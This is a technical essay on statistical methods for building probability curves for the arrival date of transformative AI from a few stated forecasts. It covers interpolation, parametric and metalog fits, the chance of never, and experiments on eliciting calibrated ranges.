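The table gives the results of four of these methods. The last two columns are the probabilities of arrival in the twelve months before and after the 2040 point.

| Method | By 2033 | By 2045 | Year before 2040 | Year after 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 25.0% | 55.0% | 3.75% | 1.0% |
| Natural cubic spline | 24.3% | 58.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% |
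| Monotone cubic (PCHIP) | 24.5% | 57.2% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Straight lines, log-odds against log-time | 25.0% | 55.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% |

The choice of curve hardly affects the figure for 2033, because the stated points on either side are only six years apart and the slopes around them are similar. It matters more in the next gap, which is ten years long and starts with a sharp change of slope. The figures for 2045 differ by almost four percentage points, and those for the year after 2040 differ by a factor of nearly three.

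The smooth curves seem to give Cotra's reader the gradual decline after 2040 that he or she wanted. But they must still reach 60% by 2050, so any probability they add to the early 2040s comes from the late 2040s. The natural spline leaves 1.1% for 2045 to 2050. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2045, the spline implies less than a 3% chance that it will arrive in the next five years, compared with 11% under straight lines. No method of interpolation can address the reader's real objection, which was that 60% by 2050 was too low.

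The ranking of the methods depends on the points, so the table doesn't show which is best in general. Straight lines, though, never add a dip when the points pass the single-peak test. We would have learned more about Cotra's distribution from one more number, her probability by 2045, than from any choice of method.

### Whether the curve should hit the points exactly

All the methods so far treat 35% as exactly 35%. The argument for this is that the forecaster gave only these numbers, and a curve that misses them changes her forecast.

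The case against drawing the curve exactly through the stated points is that Cotra probably didn't mean exactly 35%. Every number in her post was a multiple of five. *Prior elicitation and evaluation of imprecise judgements for Bayesian analysis* (Daneshkhah, Hosseinian-Far and colleagues) describes an expert who thinks an event is quite unlikely. She can easily say that its probability is below 45% but struggles to say whether it is closer to 10% or 20%. The number she reports may be chosen somewhat arbitrarily from the low end of the scale, and her later answers then depend on it.

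Rounding distorts the cumulative curve only slightly, but it distorts the slope a lot. If each stated probability could be off by 2.5 percentage points, the probability of arrival between two dates could be off by 5 points, and the average per year by 5 divided by the number of years between them. That is 1.25 points in either direction for the four years up to 2040, and half a point for the ten years after.

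| | 2036 | 2040 | 2050 | Per year, 2036–2040 | Per year, 2040–2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 35% | 50% | 60% | 3.75% | 1.0% |
| Gentlest drop within rounding | 37.5% | 47.5% | 62.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Steepest drop within rounding | 32.5% | 52.5% | 57.5% | 5.0% | 0.5% |

The drop at 2040 could therefore be anywhere from modest to tenfold. A curve that passes exactly through the stated points reproduces the rounding in those numbers as well as the belief behind them.

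Asking an expert for more points doesn't solve this problem. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* describes an expert whose beliefs follow a normal distribution and who gives five quantiles instead of three. If the fit allows for errors of 2.5 percentage points in her probabilities, a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails, still fits her answers.

Most analysts already accept a curve that misses the stated points slightly. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes the usual approach as choosing the curve with the smallest total squared difference between stated and fitted cumulative probabilities. Analysts normally choose from a family of curves defined by a formula, so the size of the misses depends on how well that formula suits the forecaster's beliefs, not on how precisely she stated them.

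Penalised smoothing makes the trade-off explicit. The analyst picks the curve that minimises

(sum of squared misses) + λ × (roughness)

where roughness might be the integral of the squared rate of change of the per-year probability. With λ close to zero, the curve passes through every point. As λ grows, the per-year probability flattens out and the misses get larger. The analyst can also require that the per-year probability is never negative and has only one peak.

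The method's weakness is that the forecaster's answers don't determine λ. Because her answers are rounded, a sensible limit is to increase λ only until the largest miss reaches 2.5 points. Smoothing beyond that overrides what she said. The analyst should also publish the misses next to the curve.

Matching the stated points exactly is a good default when they pass the single-peak test and the user needs only cumulative probabilities. When the user needs per-year probabilities, or the points fail the test by an amount that rounding could explain, letting the curve miss the points slightly and disclosing the misses gives a more faithful curve.

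### Putting a probability on the curve itself

Oakley and O'Hagan (2007) objected that the standard approach forces the expert's beliefs into a convenient family of distributions and ignores others that would also have fitted. In their alternative, an analyst treats the expert's curve as unknown and tries to infer it from her answers.

Daneshkhah and colleagues set out the steps. The analyst begins with a rough guess g at the shape of the expert's distribution, usually a normal curve whose centre and width he doesn't yet know. He then allows her true curve f to depart from g. The departures follow a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Its covariance for two dates s and t is

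σ² × g(s) × g(t) × exp( −(s − t)² / (2vb) )

Here σ² controls how far f can depart from g, v is the variance of g, and b controls smoothness. The proportional departure is nearly the same at dates close together and varies independently at distant dates.

Each stated probability is an area under the curve f. In a Gaussian process, areas and heights have a joint normal distribution, so the analyst can use a standard formula to update the curve to match the stated areas. He repeats the calculation for many plausible values of the centre, width and smoothness, draws possible curves each time, and discards any that go below zero. The average of the remaining curves is his best estimate, and their spread shows how uncertain he is at each date.

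That uncertainty is about what the forecaster believes, and it would exist even if she were certain about AI. For a forecast like Cotra's, it would be largest in the long gaps between stated points, where the four methods in the table disagree most.

This framework can easily account for rounding. Daneshkhah and colleagues had experts place a fixed number of gaming chips into bins. With 20 chips, every stated probability is a multiple of 5%. They model each stated probability as the true one plus an error spread evenly between −a and a, with the errors adding up to zero. Including this error widens the analyst's band of possible curves without changing the expert's beliefs.

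Wadsworth and Niemi (2025), in *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model*, found that most existing methods of matching quantiles, including splines and least squares, don't properly account for errors in the quantiles. Their own model does, but it assumes that the quantiles come from a random sample of n observations. At the median, rounding to the nearest 5% produces about as much error as a sample of 1,200 would. At the 5% point, the same sample would produce less than half as much error, but the rounding error would be the same size. The model therefore suits the computer-generated flu forecasts they applied it to better than it suits a person's round numbers.

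Mikkola and colleagues note that Oakley and O'Hagan's method can understate the analyst's uncertainty in the tails. This happens because the covariance formula makes possible departures from g proportional to g, and a normal curve is almost zero far from its centre. *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions* (Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley, 2007) extends the method to distributions with heavier tails. It also includes judgements about the slope of f, so an analyst could use a remark like Cotra's that the yearly probability was rising in the early 2030s. Unlike a straight line, which anyone can check, such a calculation is too complex for most readers of an AI forecast to check.

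### When a smooth shape hides two peaks

Smoothing a distribution can also remove real features. Economists have documented this in forecasts of American economic growth. A popular method, which the International Monetary Fund also uses, estimates four quantiles of next quarter's or next year's growth, then fits a skewed-t distribution to them. The skewed-t is a bell shape with adjustable lopsidedness and tails, and it always has one peak.

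Mitchell, Poon and Zhu (2023), in *Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, compared this method with drawing straight lines between 19 quantiles and adding normal tails at the ends. They began with simulated data, where they knew the true distribution, and measured the Kullback–Leibler distance between it and each fitted curve, which is zero for a perfect fit.

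| True distribution | Sample size | Straight lines | Skewed-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak (normal) | 100 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two peaks | 100 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Two peaks | 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Three peaks | 100 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Three peaks | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

When the true distribution had one peak, the methods did equally well. When it had two or three, the skewed-t was far off, and ten times as much data barely helped, because a skewed-t can have only one peak.

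Mitchell and colleagues then applied both methods to actual growth data. For 2008, during the financial crisis, the straight-line method showed several peaks, while the skewed-t showed a single lopsided hump. An economist who saw only the hump would have concluded that the risks were tilted towards a recession, but missed that the forecast contained distinct outcomes with less likely ones in between. They caution that the peaks may partly reflect the choice of predictors, and the evidence for several peaks was weaker when they used only data available at the time. On average, the two methods were almost equally accurate, since periods with several peaks were rare and short.

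Straight lines can produce false peaks, but in the simulations this happened only with very small samples of about 25. The number of quantiles mattered more. With only four or nine, the straight-line method often missed real peaks. AI forecasters seldom give more than that, so joining their numbers with straight lines may miss a second peak. If a forecaster says that transformative AI will come either soon or much later, the interviewer needs to ask for her probabilities at the start and end of the period in between, when she thinks it is unlikely to arrive.

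## Choosing a formula for the curve, its tail and the chance of never

Interpolation only covers the years between the stated points. Cotra's last point is 60% by 2050, and none of her numbers determines how the other 40% is spread over later years. Wadsworth and Niemi note that quantiles give no information about the distribution below the lowest one or above the highest. An analyst can fill both gaps with a parametric family. Its formula also fixes the hazard in years the forecaster never mentioned, so choosing a family means assuming something about AI progress.

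### Four families and their hazards

Analysts often use four families of distributions for waiting times, each with two adjustable numbers. In the table, t is the number of years from the date of the forecast, and Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard normal distribution.

| Family | Probability of arrival within t years | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | area up to t under the curve t^(k−1) e^(−t/θ), scaled so that the total is 1 | rises from zero and levels off at 1/θ if k > 1; falls to 1/θ if k < 1 |
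| Weibull | 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k) | keeps rising if k > 1; keeps falling if k < 1 |
| Lognormal | Φ((ln t − μ)/σ) | rises from zero to a peak, then falls towards zero |
| Log-logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)) | rises, then falls towards zero if β > 1; only falls if β ≤ 1 |

The gamma and the Weibull both have a constant hazard when k = 1.

When k is a whole number, a gamma distribution describes the wait for k breakthroughs in a row, each with a constant hazard and an average wait of θ years. At first, several breakthroughs remain, so arrival is unlikely. After a long wait, probably only the last one remains, and the hazard levels off at the rate for a single breakthrough. A forecaster who chooses this shape assumes that a century of failure would not make success in the following year any less likely.

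A Weibull with k above 1 suits someone who thinks progress accumulates and each year without arrival brings the goal closer. With k = 2, the hazard grows in proportion to the time elapsed. A Weibull with k below 1 suits someone who thinks current methods will either work soon or turn out to lack something important.

The lognormal arises when the wait is the product of many independent uncertain factors. It suits a forecaster who isn't sure whether the problem will take years, decades or centuries. Its hazard rises while research matures, then falls, because a long enough run of failure is evidence that the problem is much harder than it looked. The log-logistic has a similar shape with a heavier tail. Far in the future its hazard is close to β/t, so it halves when the elapsed time doubles.

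### Two adjustable numbers and three stated points

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. If the hazard is constant between her points, it rises from 2.1% a year in the first 5 years to 3.8% in the next 15 and 5.2% in the 30 after that.

Three of the four families become straight lines when a suitable transform of p is plotted against ln t. The transform is Φ⁻¹(p) for a lognormal, which gives a slope of 1/σ, the log-odds of p for a log-logistic, and ln(−ln(1 − p)) for a Weibull. Each family has only two parameters, which set the line's height and slope, so it can match three points exactly only if they happen to lie on one line. The gamma has no such transform, but it also has two parameters and generally can't match three points exactly.

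The forecaster's points rule out every lognormal. The 10% and 90% points of a standard normal lie 1.2816 either side of the middle, so the two gaps between her dates each imply a value for σ:

- lower gap: (ln 20 − ln 5) / 1.2816 = 1.08
- upper gap: (ln 50 − ln 20) / 1.2816 = 0.71

A lognormal has a single σ, so the ratio of the 90% date to the median must equal the ratio of the median to the 10% date. Her median is four times her 10% date, so a lognormal would put her 90% date at 80 years instead of 50.

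The usual remedy is a least-squares fit, which lets the curve miss some of the stated probabilities. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events*, note that analysts either fit one family of distributions or fit several and compare them. Perepolkin, Lindström and Sahlin (2025), in *Quantile-Parameterized Distributions for Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, add that the choice often depends partly on which families the software supports.

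The gamma fits this forecaster's answers well. The best fit has k = 1.59 and θ = 15.5 years, and gives 9.5%, 50.4% and 89.5%. Each error is about half a percentage point, far less than the rounding in her answers. The best Weibull, with k = 1.33 and λ = 26.5 years, fits even better. The best lognormal gives 6.5%, 52.8% and 86.8%, because its hazard peaks after about 16 years and then falls, while her answers imply a hazard that keeps rising. These fits minimise squared errors in the probabilities; minimising errors in the dates would change them somewhat. A gamma can fit much worse when the answers are different, such as 10% within 5 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 40, which matters when researchers fit one to every survey respondent.

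### Distributions built from the stated points

Some families have formulas that the analyst can solve to match the stated points exactly. Perepolkin and colleagues review these under the name "quantile-parameterized distributions". The most flexible is the metalog, which the decision analyst Thomas Keelin published in 2016. It starts from the logistic distribution, a bell shape whose quantiles are

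date = μ + s × ln(u / (1 − u))

where u is the probability of arrival by that date. Keelin replaced the constants μ and s with polynomials in u − 0.5. With three terms, this gives

date = a₁ + a₂ ln(u / (1 − u)) + a₃ (u − 0.5) ln(u / (1 − u))

The unknown coefficients a₁, a₂ and a₃ only ever appear multiplied by known numbers, so each stated point gives one linear equation. For 10%, 50% and 90%, the equations are:

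- 5 = a₁ − 2.197 a₂ + 0.879 a₃
- 20 = a₁
- 50 = a₁ + 2.197 a₂ + 0.879 a₃

Subtracting the first from the third gives a₂ = 10.24, and adding them gives a₃ = 8.53. The curve then passes through all three points. If there are more points than terms, the analyst can fit the curve by least squares instead, but it will generally miss some of the points.

This version of the metalog has no lower bound, however, and its date reaches zero (today) at u = 0.04, so the curve implies a 4% chance that transformative AI has already arrived. Deleting that part and scaling up the rest changes the three probabilities to 6.2%, 47.9% and 89.6%, which no longer match the ones the forecaster stated.

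The better fix is to apply the same formula to the logarithm of the waiting time, which can't produce a date before today. *The Metalog Distributions and Extremely Accurate Sums of Lognormals in Closed Form* (Keelin, Chrisman and Savage, 2019) uses this version for quantities that can't be negative. The left-hand sides of the equations become ln 5, ln 20 and ln 50, and the solution is a₁ = 2.996, a₂ = 0.524 and a₃ = −0.267. The curve starts at 0% today and still matches all three points.

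Wilson and colleagues suggest a different three-parameter curve, the shifted log-logistic, which is a log-logistic with an adjustable starting date. Fitted to these points, the curve starts ten years ago and puts 3% of the probability before today. Any formula with a fitted starting date needs to be checked for probability that falls before today.

The Johnson-type distributions, which Hadlock and Bickel introduced in 2017, let the analyst set the bound. Perepolkin and colleagues give the formula for the version with only a lower bound. With that bound at today, it is

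t = θ × exp( λ sinh( asinh(δz) + asinh(δγ) ) )

where z = Φ⁻¹(u), and sinh and asinh are the hyperbolic sine and its inverse. No system of equations is needed, because the four constants come directly from the logarithms of the three dates. Here θ = 50, δ = 0.594, λ = 1.204 and γ = −1.282. If the two gaps between the logarithms were equal, the curve would reduce to a lognormal. The formula requires the median and two probabilities equally far from it, such as 10% and 90%.

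### The next three years and the next century

The curves differ in what they give for the years outside the stated range.

| Curve | Within 5 years | Within 20 | Within 50 | Within 3 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 9.5% | 50.4% | 89.5% | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Weibull | 10.3% | 49.8% | 90.2% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Lognormal | 6.5% | 52.8% | 86.8% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Log-logistic | 6.4% | 52.2% | 87.1% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
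| Metalog, unbounded | 10% | 50% | 90% | 7.0%, of which 4.0% before today | 0.4% |
| Metalog, bounded below | 10% | 50% | 90% | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Johnson-type, bounded below | 10% | 50% | 90% | 4.6% | 0.4% |

The lognormal and log-logistic give low probabilities for the next three years mainly because they miss the first stated probability. The four curves that start today and come within about half a percentage point of every stated probability give fairly similar figures, from 4.5% to 5.4%. Someone planning for the near term can use any of these four.

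The same four curves differ almost sixfold in the probability they assign to arrival more than 100 years from now. The bounded metalog and the Johnson-type curve both start today and match all three points exactly, but the metalog puts about five times as much probability beyond 100 years.

To choose between such tails, Perepolkin and colleagues suggest asking the expert for one more quantile, outside the original three. If the answer lies further out than the fitted curve implies, the analyst should try a distribution with a heavier tail. For AI, a conditional question may be easier to answer than one about a 99% date. The interviewer can ask, if the next 50 years passed without transformative AI, how likely it would be to arrive in the 50 years after that. The bounded metalog implies 83%, and the Johnson-type curve more than 96%. Anyone who thinks 50 years without transformative AI would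 be a bad sign for the 50 after that should choose the metalog or a distribution with a heavier tail.

### When the solved curve is not a distribution

Solving the equations for a metalog always gives coefficients, but they don't always describe a probability distribution. As the probability u rises, the date must get later. The rate at which it does so is

a₂ / (u(1 − u)) + a₃ [ (u − 0.5) / (u(1 − u)) + ln(u / (1 − u)) ]

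and the per-year probability is 1 divided by this rate. If the rate is negative for some u, so is the per-year probability, and the solution is invalid. Keelin and colleagues call such coefficients infeasible.

With three terms, the rate stays positive as long as a₂ is positive and a₃ is between about −1.67 and 1.67 times a₂. For 10%, 50% and 90% dates, neither gap can therefore be more than about five times the other. The forecaster who says 5, 10 and 40 years has an upper gap six times her lower one, and the unbounded metalog gives her a 5% date of 5.4 years, later than her 10% date of 5 years. The version bounded below avoids this because it fits the logarithms of the dates, and the gap between ln 10 and ln 40 is only twice the gap between ln 5 and ln 10.

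Myerson's distribution (a shifted lognormal in the same review) and the Johnson-type curves are always valid, because they transform a valid distribution in ways that preserve the order of the dates. But Perepolkin and colleagues warn against some variants of Myerson's distribution. A variant built on the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution has a spike in per-year probability next to the lower bound. In an AI forecast with the bound near today, this would look like a belief that arrival is imminent.

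The metalog can take more than a dozen points, but extra terms can also distort the curve's shape. With 5% by 2026 among them, Cotra's five points pass the single-peak test. The unbounded five-term metalog through them is valid, yet its per-year probability rises to 3.0% in 2028, dips to 2.7% around 2030 and then climbs to more than 5% in the mid-2030s. It also puts 2.6% of the probability before 2022 and the 90% date around 2369. The 90% date is so late because her last two points are far apart and the polynomial continues that slowdown for centuries. An analyst who fits this many terms should plot the per-year probability and check dates well beyond the last point.

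Metalogs make it easy to combine forecasts. Keelin and colleagues prove that if two forecasters give dates for the same probabilities, and each forecaster's dates have a valid unbounded metalog, then the averaged dates have one too. For the version bounded below, the analyst averages the logarithms of the waiting times instead of the dates.

### Formulas chosen for a reason

An analyst can also derive the curve from an argument about how research succeeds. Davidson (2021) did this for Open Philanthropy in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into AI research since 1956 and that it hadn't yet produced AGI. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost.

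He started with Laplace's rule of succession, which treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. It assumes at first that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With 64 failures by 2020, this gives 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule gives researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. He therefore made the chance of success in the first year an input, 1/N, and added a second input v, which controls how quickly failures reduce it. After n failures, the hazard is

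1 / (N + n/v)

Davidson calls v the number of "virtual successes", as if the forecaster had already seen that many. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) gives an example with N = 100. After 100 failures the hazard falls from 1/100 to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. A forecaster with a high v was already confident about the difficulty and learns little from failure.

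With v = 1, the hazard is 1/(N + n), which is also the hazard of a log-logistic with α = N and β = 1. The tail is very long. For N = 300, Davidson's central estimate, the median wait is about 300 years from 1956, and AGI has a 20% chance of taking more than 1,200 years. With v = 0.5, that chance is 33%.

He defends the falling hazard with an extreme case. A yearly chance of 1/300 may be reasonable at the start, but not after 10,000 years of failed effort, and a constant hazard would keep it at 1/300. A normal distribution is worse because its hazard keeps rising, so after 500 years of failure the forecaster would still be raising the yearly chance of success. The same objection applies to the Weibull that fitted the running example, whose hazard rises from 2.9% a year after 5 years to 6.2% after 50 and 7.7% after 100.

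The argument is strong for the distant tail but weaker for the next few decades. Davidson acknowledges that if the hazard only falls, AGI is more likely to arrive in the first year of research than in any later year. So he also tried models in which several independent steps must all succeed, each with its own rule-of-succession prior. The hazard then starts near zero, rises and later falls slowly, much like a lognormal's hazard. He found this more intuitive, since AGI seemed more likely to appear in 1970 than in 1957. After a few decades the two kinds of model agreed within a factor of two, because he assumed nothing about how many steps remained.

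That assumption is the crux. Davidson deliberately excluded evidence about how close AI systems were to AGI, so his 8% by 2036 was a starting point for a forecast. Someone who thinks only one or two steps remain, and that researchers are getting closer to them, has reason to expect a rising hazard. The forecaster with dates of 5, 20 and 50 years must hold a view like this, because no choice of N and v makes the hazard rise. She can still agree with Davidson about the far future and choose a curve whose hazard eventually falls, such as the bounded metalog.

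### Mixtures of scenarios

Laplace's rule is itself a mixture. For any given chance of success the hazard is constant, and it falls only because failure shifts belief towards the lower chances. The same happens when a forecaster mixes a few scenarios. If scenario i has weight wᵢ, hazard hᵢ(t) and a probability Sᵢ(t) of no arrival by time t, the overall hazard is

h(t) = Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(t) hᵢ(t) / Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(t)

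A scenario in which transformative AI arrives early loses weight with every year that passes without it. The correct procedure is to average the scenarios' cumulative curves, which makes this adjustment automatically. Averaging their hazards with fixed weights gives inconsistent answers.

Davidson illustrates the mistake with a button that either makes a sound on half of all presses or never makes one, with equal probability. Someone who never updates those weights gives each press a 25% chance of making a sound and calculates a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. But there is a 50% chance that the button never makes a sound, so the true probability can't exceed 50%, and the correct figure is 44%.

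The adjustment can be large for AGI too. Davidson gave equal weight in 1956 to first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. By 2020, the continued absence of AGI had changed the weights to about 7%, 36% and 56%. The probability of AGI by 2036 was then 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if he had kept the weights equal.

Fitting a mixture takes more information than most forecasters give. A mixture of two lognormal scenarios has five adjustable numbers, two for each curve and one for the weight, so many mixtures match three stated points. An interviewer who wants to use a mixture should ask how likely each scenario is, and then ask for at least two dates within each.

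### The chance of never

None of the curves so far leaves room for a chance of never. If the forecaster puts that chance at c, the full curve is

F(t) = (1 − c) × G(t)

where G(t) is the probability of arrival within t years, given that it arrives at all. G can come from any of the families above, while F levels off at 1 − c.

The analyst has to know whether the stated probabilities belong to F or to G. If they belong to F, he divides them by 1 − c before fitting. Suppose the forecaster with the 5, 20 and 50 year dates adds a 5% chance of never. Her points on G become 10.5%, 52.6% and 94.7%. These are no longer symmetrical around the median, so the Johnson-type formula doesn't apply, but the bounded metalog still does. After multiplying by 0.95 to return to F, the chance of arrival within three years is 5.1%, almost the same as before. The chance of no arrival within 100 years rises from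 1.7% to 5.5%.

Her chance of never can't be more than 10%, because she gave a 90% chance of arrival within 50 years. If she says 15%, the two answers conflict and she must change one. Fixed-probability questions make this conflict easy to miss, because an interviewer who asks for the year when the chance reaches 90% assumes there is one. So the interviewer should ask for the chance of never first.

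If the stated dates assume that the event happens, they are points on G. The plain median is the date when F reaches 50%, which is when G reaches 0.5/(1 − c). The table uses the bounded metalog to show how far this median moves when the forecaster's 5, 20 and 50 years are conditional on arrival.

| Chance of never | Value of G at the plain median | Plain median |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 20 years |
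| 10% | 55.6% | 22 years |
| 20% | 62.5% | 26 years |
| 30% | 71.4% | 31 years |
| 40% | 83.3% | 40 years |
| 50% or more | none | none |

A small chance of never makes little difference to the median here, but a 40% chance makes the plain median twice the conditional one. The gap grows quickly because a higher chance of never moves the plain median into the flat upper part of the curve. Readers who compare one forecaster's conditional median with another's plain median could mistake this gap for a disagreement about the speed of progress.

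The chance of never also rises as time passes without arrival. After t years it is

c / (c + (1 − c)(1 − G(t)))

With c = 20% and the same conditional dates, the probability that transformative AI never arrives rises to 33% after 20 years without it and 71% after 50. The overall hazard must therefore eventually fall, whichever family the analyst chose for G.

Davidson used this update to test his inputs. He started with a 20% chance, as of 1956, that AGI was impossible. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the failures up to 2020 raised that chance to only 23% and lowered the probability of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.2%. With a first-year chance of 1/10, the same failures raised it to 67%. He considered that much pessimism implausible, so he rejected such high first-year chances.

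"Never" can mean that the technology is impossible, that a catastrophe or a permanent ban prevents it, or that it takes longer than anyone cares about. A long tail can look much like the last case. In one version of Davidson's model, each 1% increase in the total years of research counts as a trial, and the number of researchers stops growing in 2100, after which each trial takes longer than the one before. If the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100, there is a 60% chance that AGI takes more than 300 years and a 51% chance that it takes more than 10,000. For a plan that ends in 2100, the interviewer can avoid the distinction by asking for the probability that the technology does not arrive by then.

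## Experiments on how to ask for the numbers

Any errors in the forecaster's answers carry over into the fitted curve, however well the analyst chose the formula. The best-documented error is overconfidence, the tendency to give ranges that are too narrow. Psychologists have run many experiments to see whether asking for ranges in a different way raises the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true value.

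### Asking for a date or for a probability

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compares asking people to name a value with asking them to name a probability. The experiment used a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) explains how an interviewer uses one. The person chooses between winning a prize if the wheel stops on the colour and winning the same prize if some event happens. The interviewer keeps changing one of the two bets until the person has no preference between them.

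In an AI forecast, the fixed-probability version would keep the coloured sector at 20% and change the year, while the fixed-year version would keep the year at 2040 and change the size of the sector. Abbas and colleagues found a slight but consistent advantage for fixing the value, which here is the year. Participants contradicted themselves less often and gave more accurate and more precise answers. They were also slightly faster, and most preferred this method. Among AI researchers, the two formats gave 50% dates that differed by a factor of two, and the advantage is too small to settle which half of the researchers to believe.

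Other experiments compare producing a range with judging one. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) summarises work in which one group gave ranges that they were supposedly 90% sure of. A second group then judged how likely those ranges were to contain the answer, and gave probabilities below 90%.

In 2004, Winman, Hansson and Juslin described a procedure in which the interviewer names a range and the person gives the probability that the true value falls inside it. If that probability is above the target, the interviewer names a narrower range, and if it is below, a wider one, until the answer matches the target. The final ranges were less overconfident than ones people produced directly, but the same people went back to narrow ranges as soon as they had to produce them directly.

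In a computerised method called *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people make a series of relative judgements instead of stating values, and the software keeps every value that their choices haven't ruled out. In four experiments, one of them a forecasting task, the method greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight direct methods and also produced more accurate best guesses.

### One range or two separate limits

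A forecaster can give an 80% range in one answer, or give its two limits separately, as a date with a 90% chance that the event comes later and a date with a 90% chance that it comes earlier. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2004 study in which Soll and Klayman found that people were more overconfident when they gave the range in one answer. They attributed this to people searching their memory twice when asked two questions. In 2005, Teigen and Jørgensen asked some people only for the lower limit and others only for the upper one. The combined range was wider than when one person gave both.

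The gain is modest, however, and Haran and colleagues did not find one in their first experiment. They asked 103 Pittsburgh residents to predict the city's high temperature one month ahead. Each person gave a 90% range in one answer and also gave the 5% and 95% quantiles separately. The hit rate was 74% with both methods, even though the separate limits averaged 33°F apart and the single ranges 24°F. Much of the extra width came from eight people whose separate limits were very far apart, so it did not raise the hit rate for everyone else.

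### Spreading probability over the whole range

The participants in that experiment also answered in a third format, which divided the full range of temperatures into bins. They gave each bin a probability so that the total was 100%. Haran and colleagues then worked out a 90% range by starting with the most likely bin and adding its neighbours.

| Participants | What they estimated | Hit rate, 90% range asked for directly | Hit rate, 90% range from bins |
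|---|---|---|---|
| 103 Pittsburgh residents | Temperature in Pittsburgh one month ahead | 74% | 88% |
| 116 Americans online | Temperature in Washington one month ahead | 29% | 74% |
| 334 people in a laboratory | Years when US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

The bins raised the hit rate in every experiment but removed the overconfidence only in the first. The weather experiments are weaker evidence than their sample sizes suggest, because all the participants in each one were predicting nearly the same few days of weather, so an unusually warm week would have affected everyone's score. The 29% also comes from only 24 people.

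The election experiment is the closest to an AI forecast because the answers were dates. Ranges from the bins averaged 36 years wide, twice as wide as the ranges people gave directly. The bins improved the spread of people's answers but not their best guesses, since the midpoints of the ranges were no closer to the truth.

Haran and colleagues argued that bins make people think about outcomes they would otherwise ignore. As evidence, they reported that people gave wider ranges in the ordinary format if they had used bins first, 21 years instead of 16.

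Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the wider ranges were an artefact of the bins. Someone who sees ten bins may feel she ought to put something in most of them, even those she considers impossible, which widens her range without changing her opinion. To avoid this, Hu and Simmons measured confidence the same way for everyone. Participants gave a best guess, some filled in bins, and then all said how likely the guess was to be right or nearly right.

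In ten preregistered studies, filling in bins usually made people more confident. In one, 583 American football fans predicted how many points a team would score. On average they gave themselves a 61% chance of being within five points, but they were that close 38% of the time. Those who had filled in bins put their chances about four percentage points higher than those who had only guessed. Another study, with 1,816 people, found a rise of about the same size, whether the bins came before or after the guess. A third study found no effect, and none of the ten found a significant fall in confidence.

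The bins still produced wider 90% ranges in most of the studies where Hu and Simmons could compare them. But in two studies, some participants first ticked the outcomes they thought possible, and more than 60% of those participants then gave some probability to outcomes they hadn't ticked. Hu and Simmons also failed to reproduce the carry-over to later ranges. They recruited all their participants online, none of them experts, and don't claim that the results apply to experts.

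The two sets of results are compatible. People put most of their probability near their best guess, which reassures them, and spread a little over everything else, which widens the range. A range that contains the true answer more often is useful to an analyst who needs a distribution, even if the improvement comes from people's reluctance to leave boxes empty. But the amount they spread then depends on how many boxes there are and where the analyst puts the boundaries.

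### How the bins shape the answer

In their second experiment, Haran and colleagues gave some people ten bins and others 20. People with 20 bins put probability in 6.4 of them on average, and people with ten used 4.2. Doubling the number of bins raised the number used by only half, so people with finer bins gave narrower ranges. A forecaster may therefore give a narrower distribution with five-year bins than with ten-year bins.

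A related effect is partition dependence, which means that people's probabilities depend on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, showed that people's answers drift towards equal probability for every event on the list. They suggested that people start from an equal split and then adjust it too little for what they know. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* extends the idea to continuous quantities and models the answer as a mixture of real belief and a prior that treats all the events as equally likely. For K bins, a simple version is

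stated probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × 1/K

where w is the strength of the pull towards an equal split.

To see how this affects a forecast, suppose that at the end of 2026 someone thinks the per-year probability will rise slowly until the 2050s. The interviewer gives her seven bins, with five-year bins for the next two decades and twenty-year bins after that, so an equal split would put 14.3% in each. The table uses a w of 0.3, chosen only for illustration.

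| Bin | Belief | Belief per year | Stated | Stated per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 4% | 0.8% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| 2032–2036 | 6% | 1.2% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| 2037–2041 | 8% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| 2042–2046 | 10% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 2.3% |
| 2047–2066 | 42% | 2.1% | 33.7% | 1.7% |
| 2067–2086 | 20% | 1.0% | 18.3% | 0.9% |
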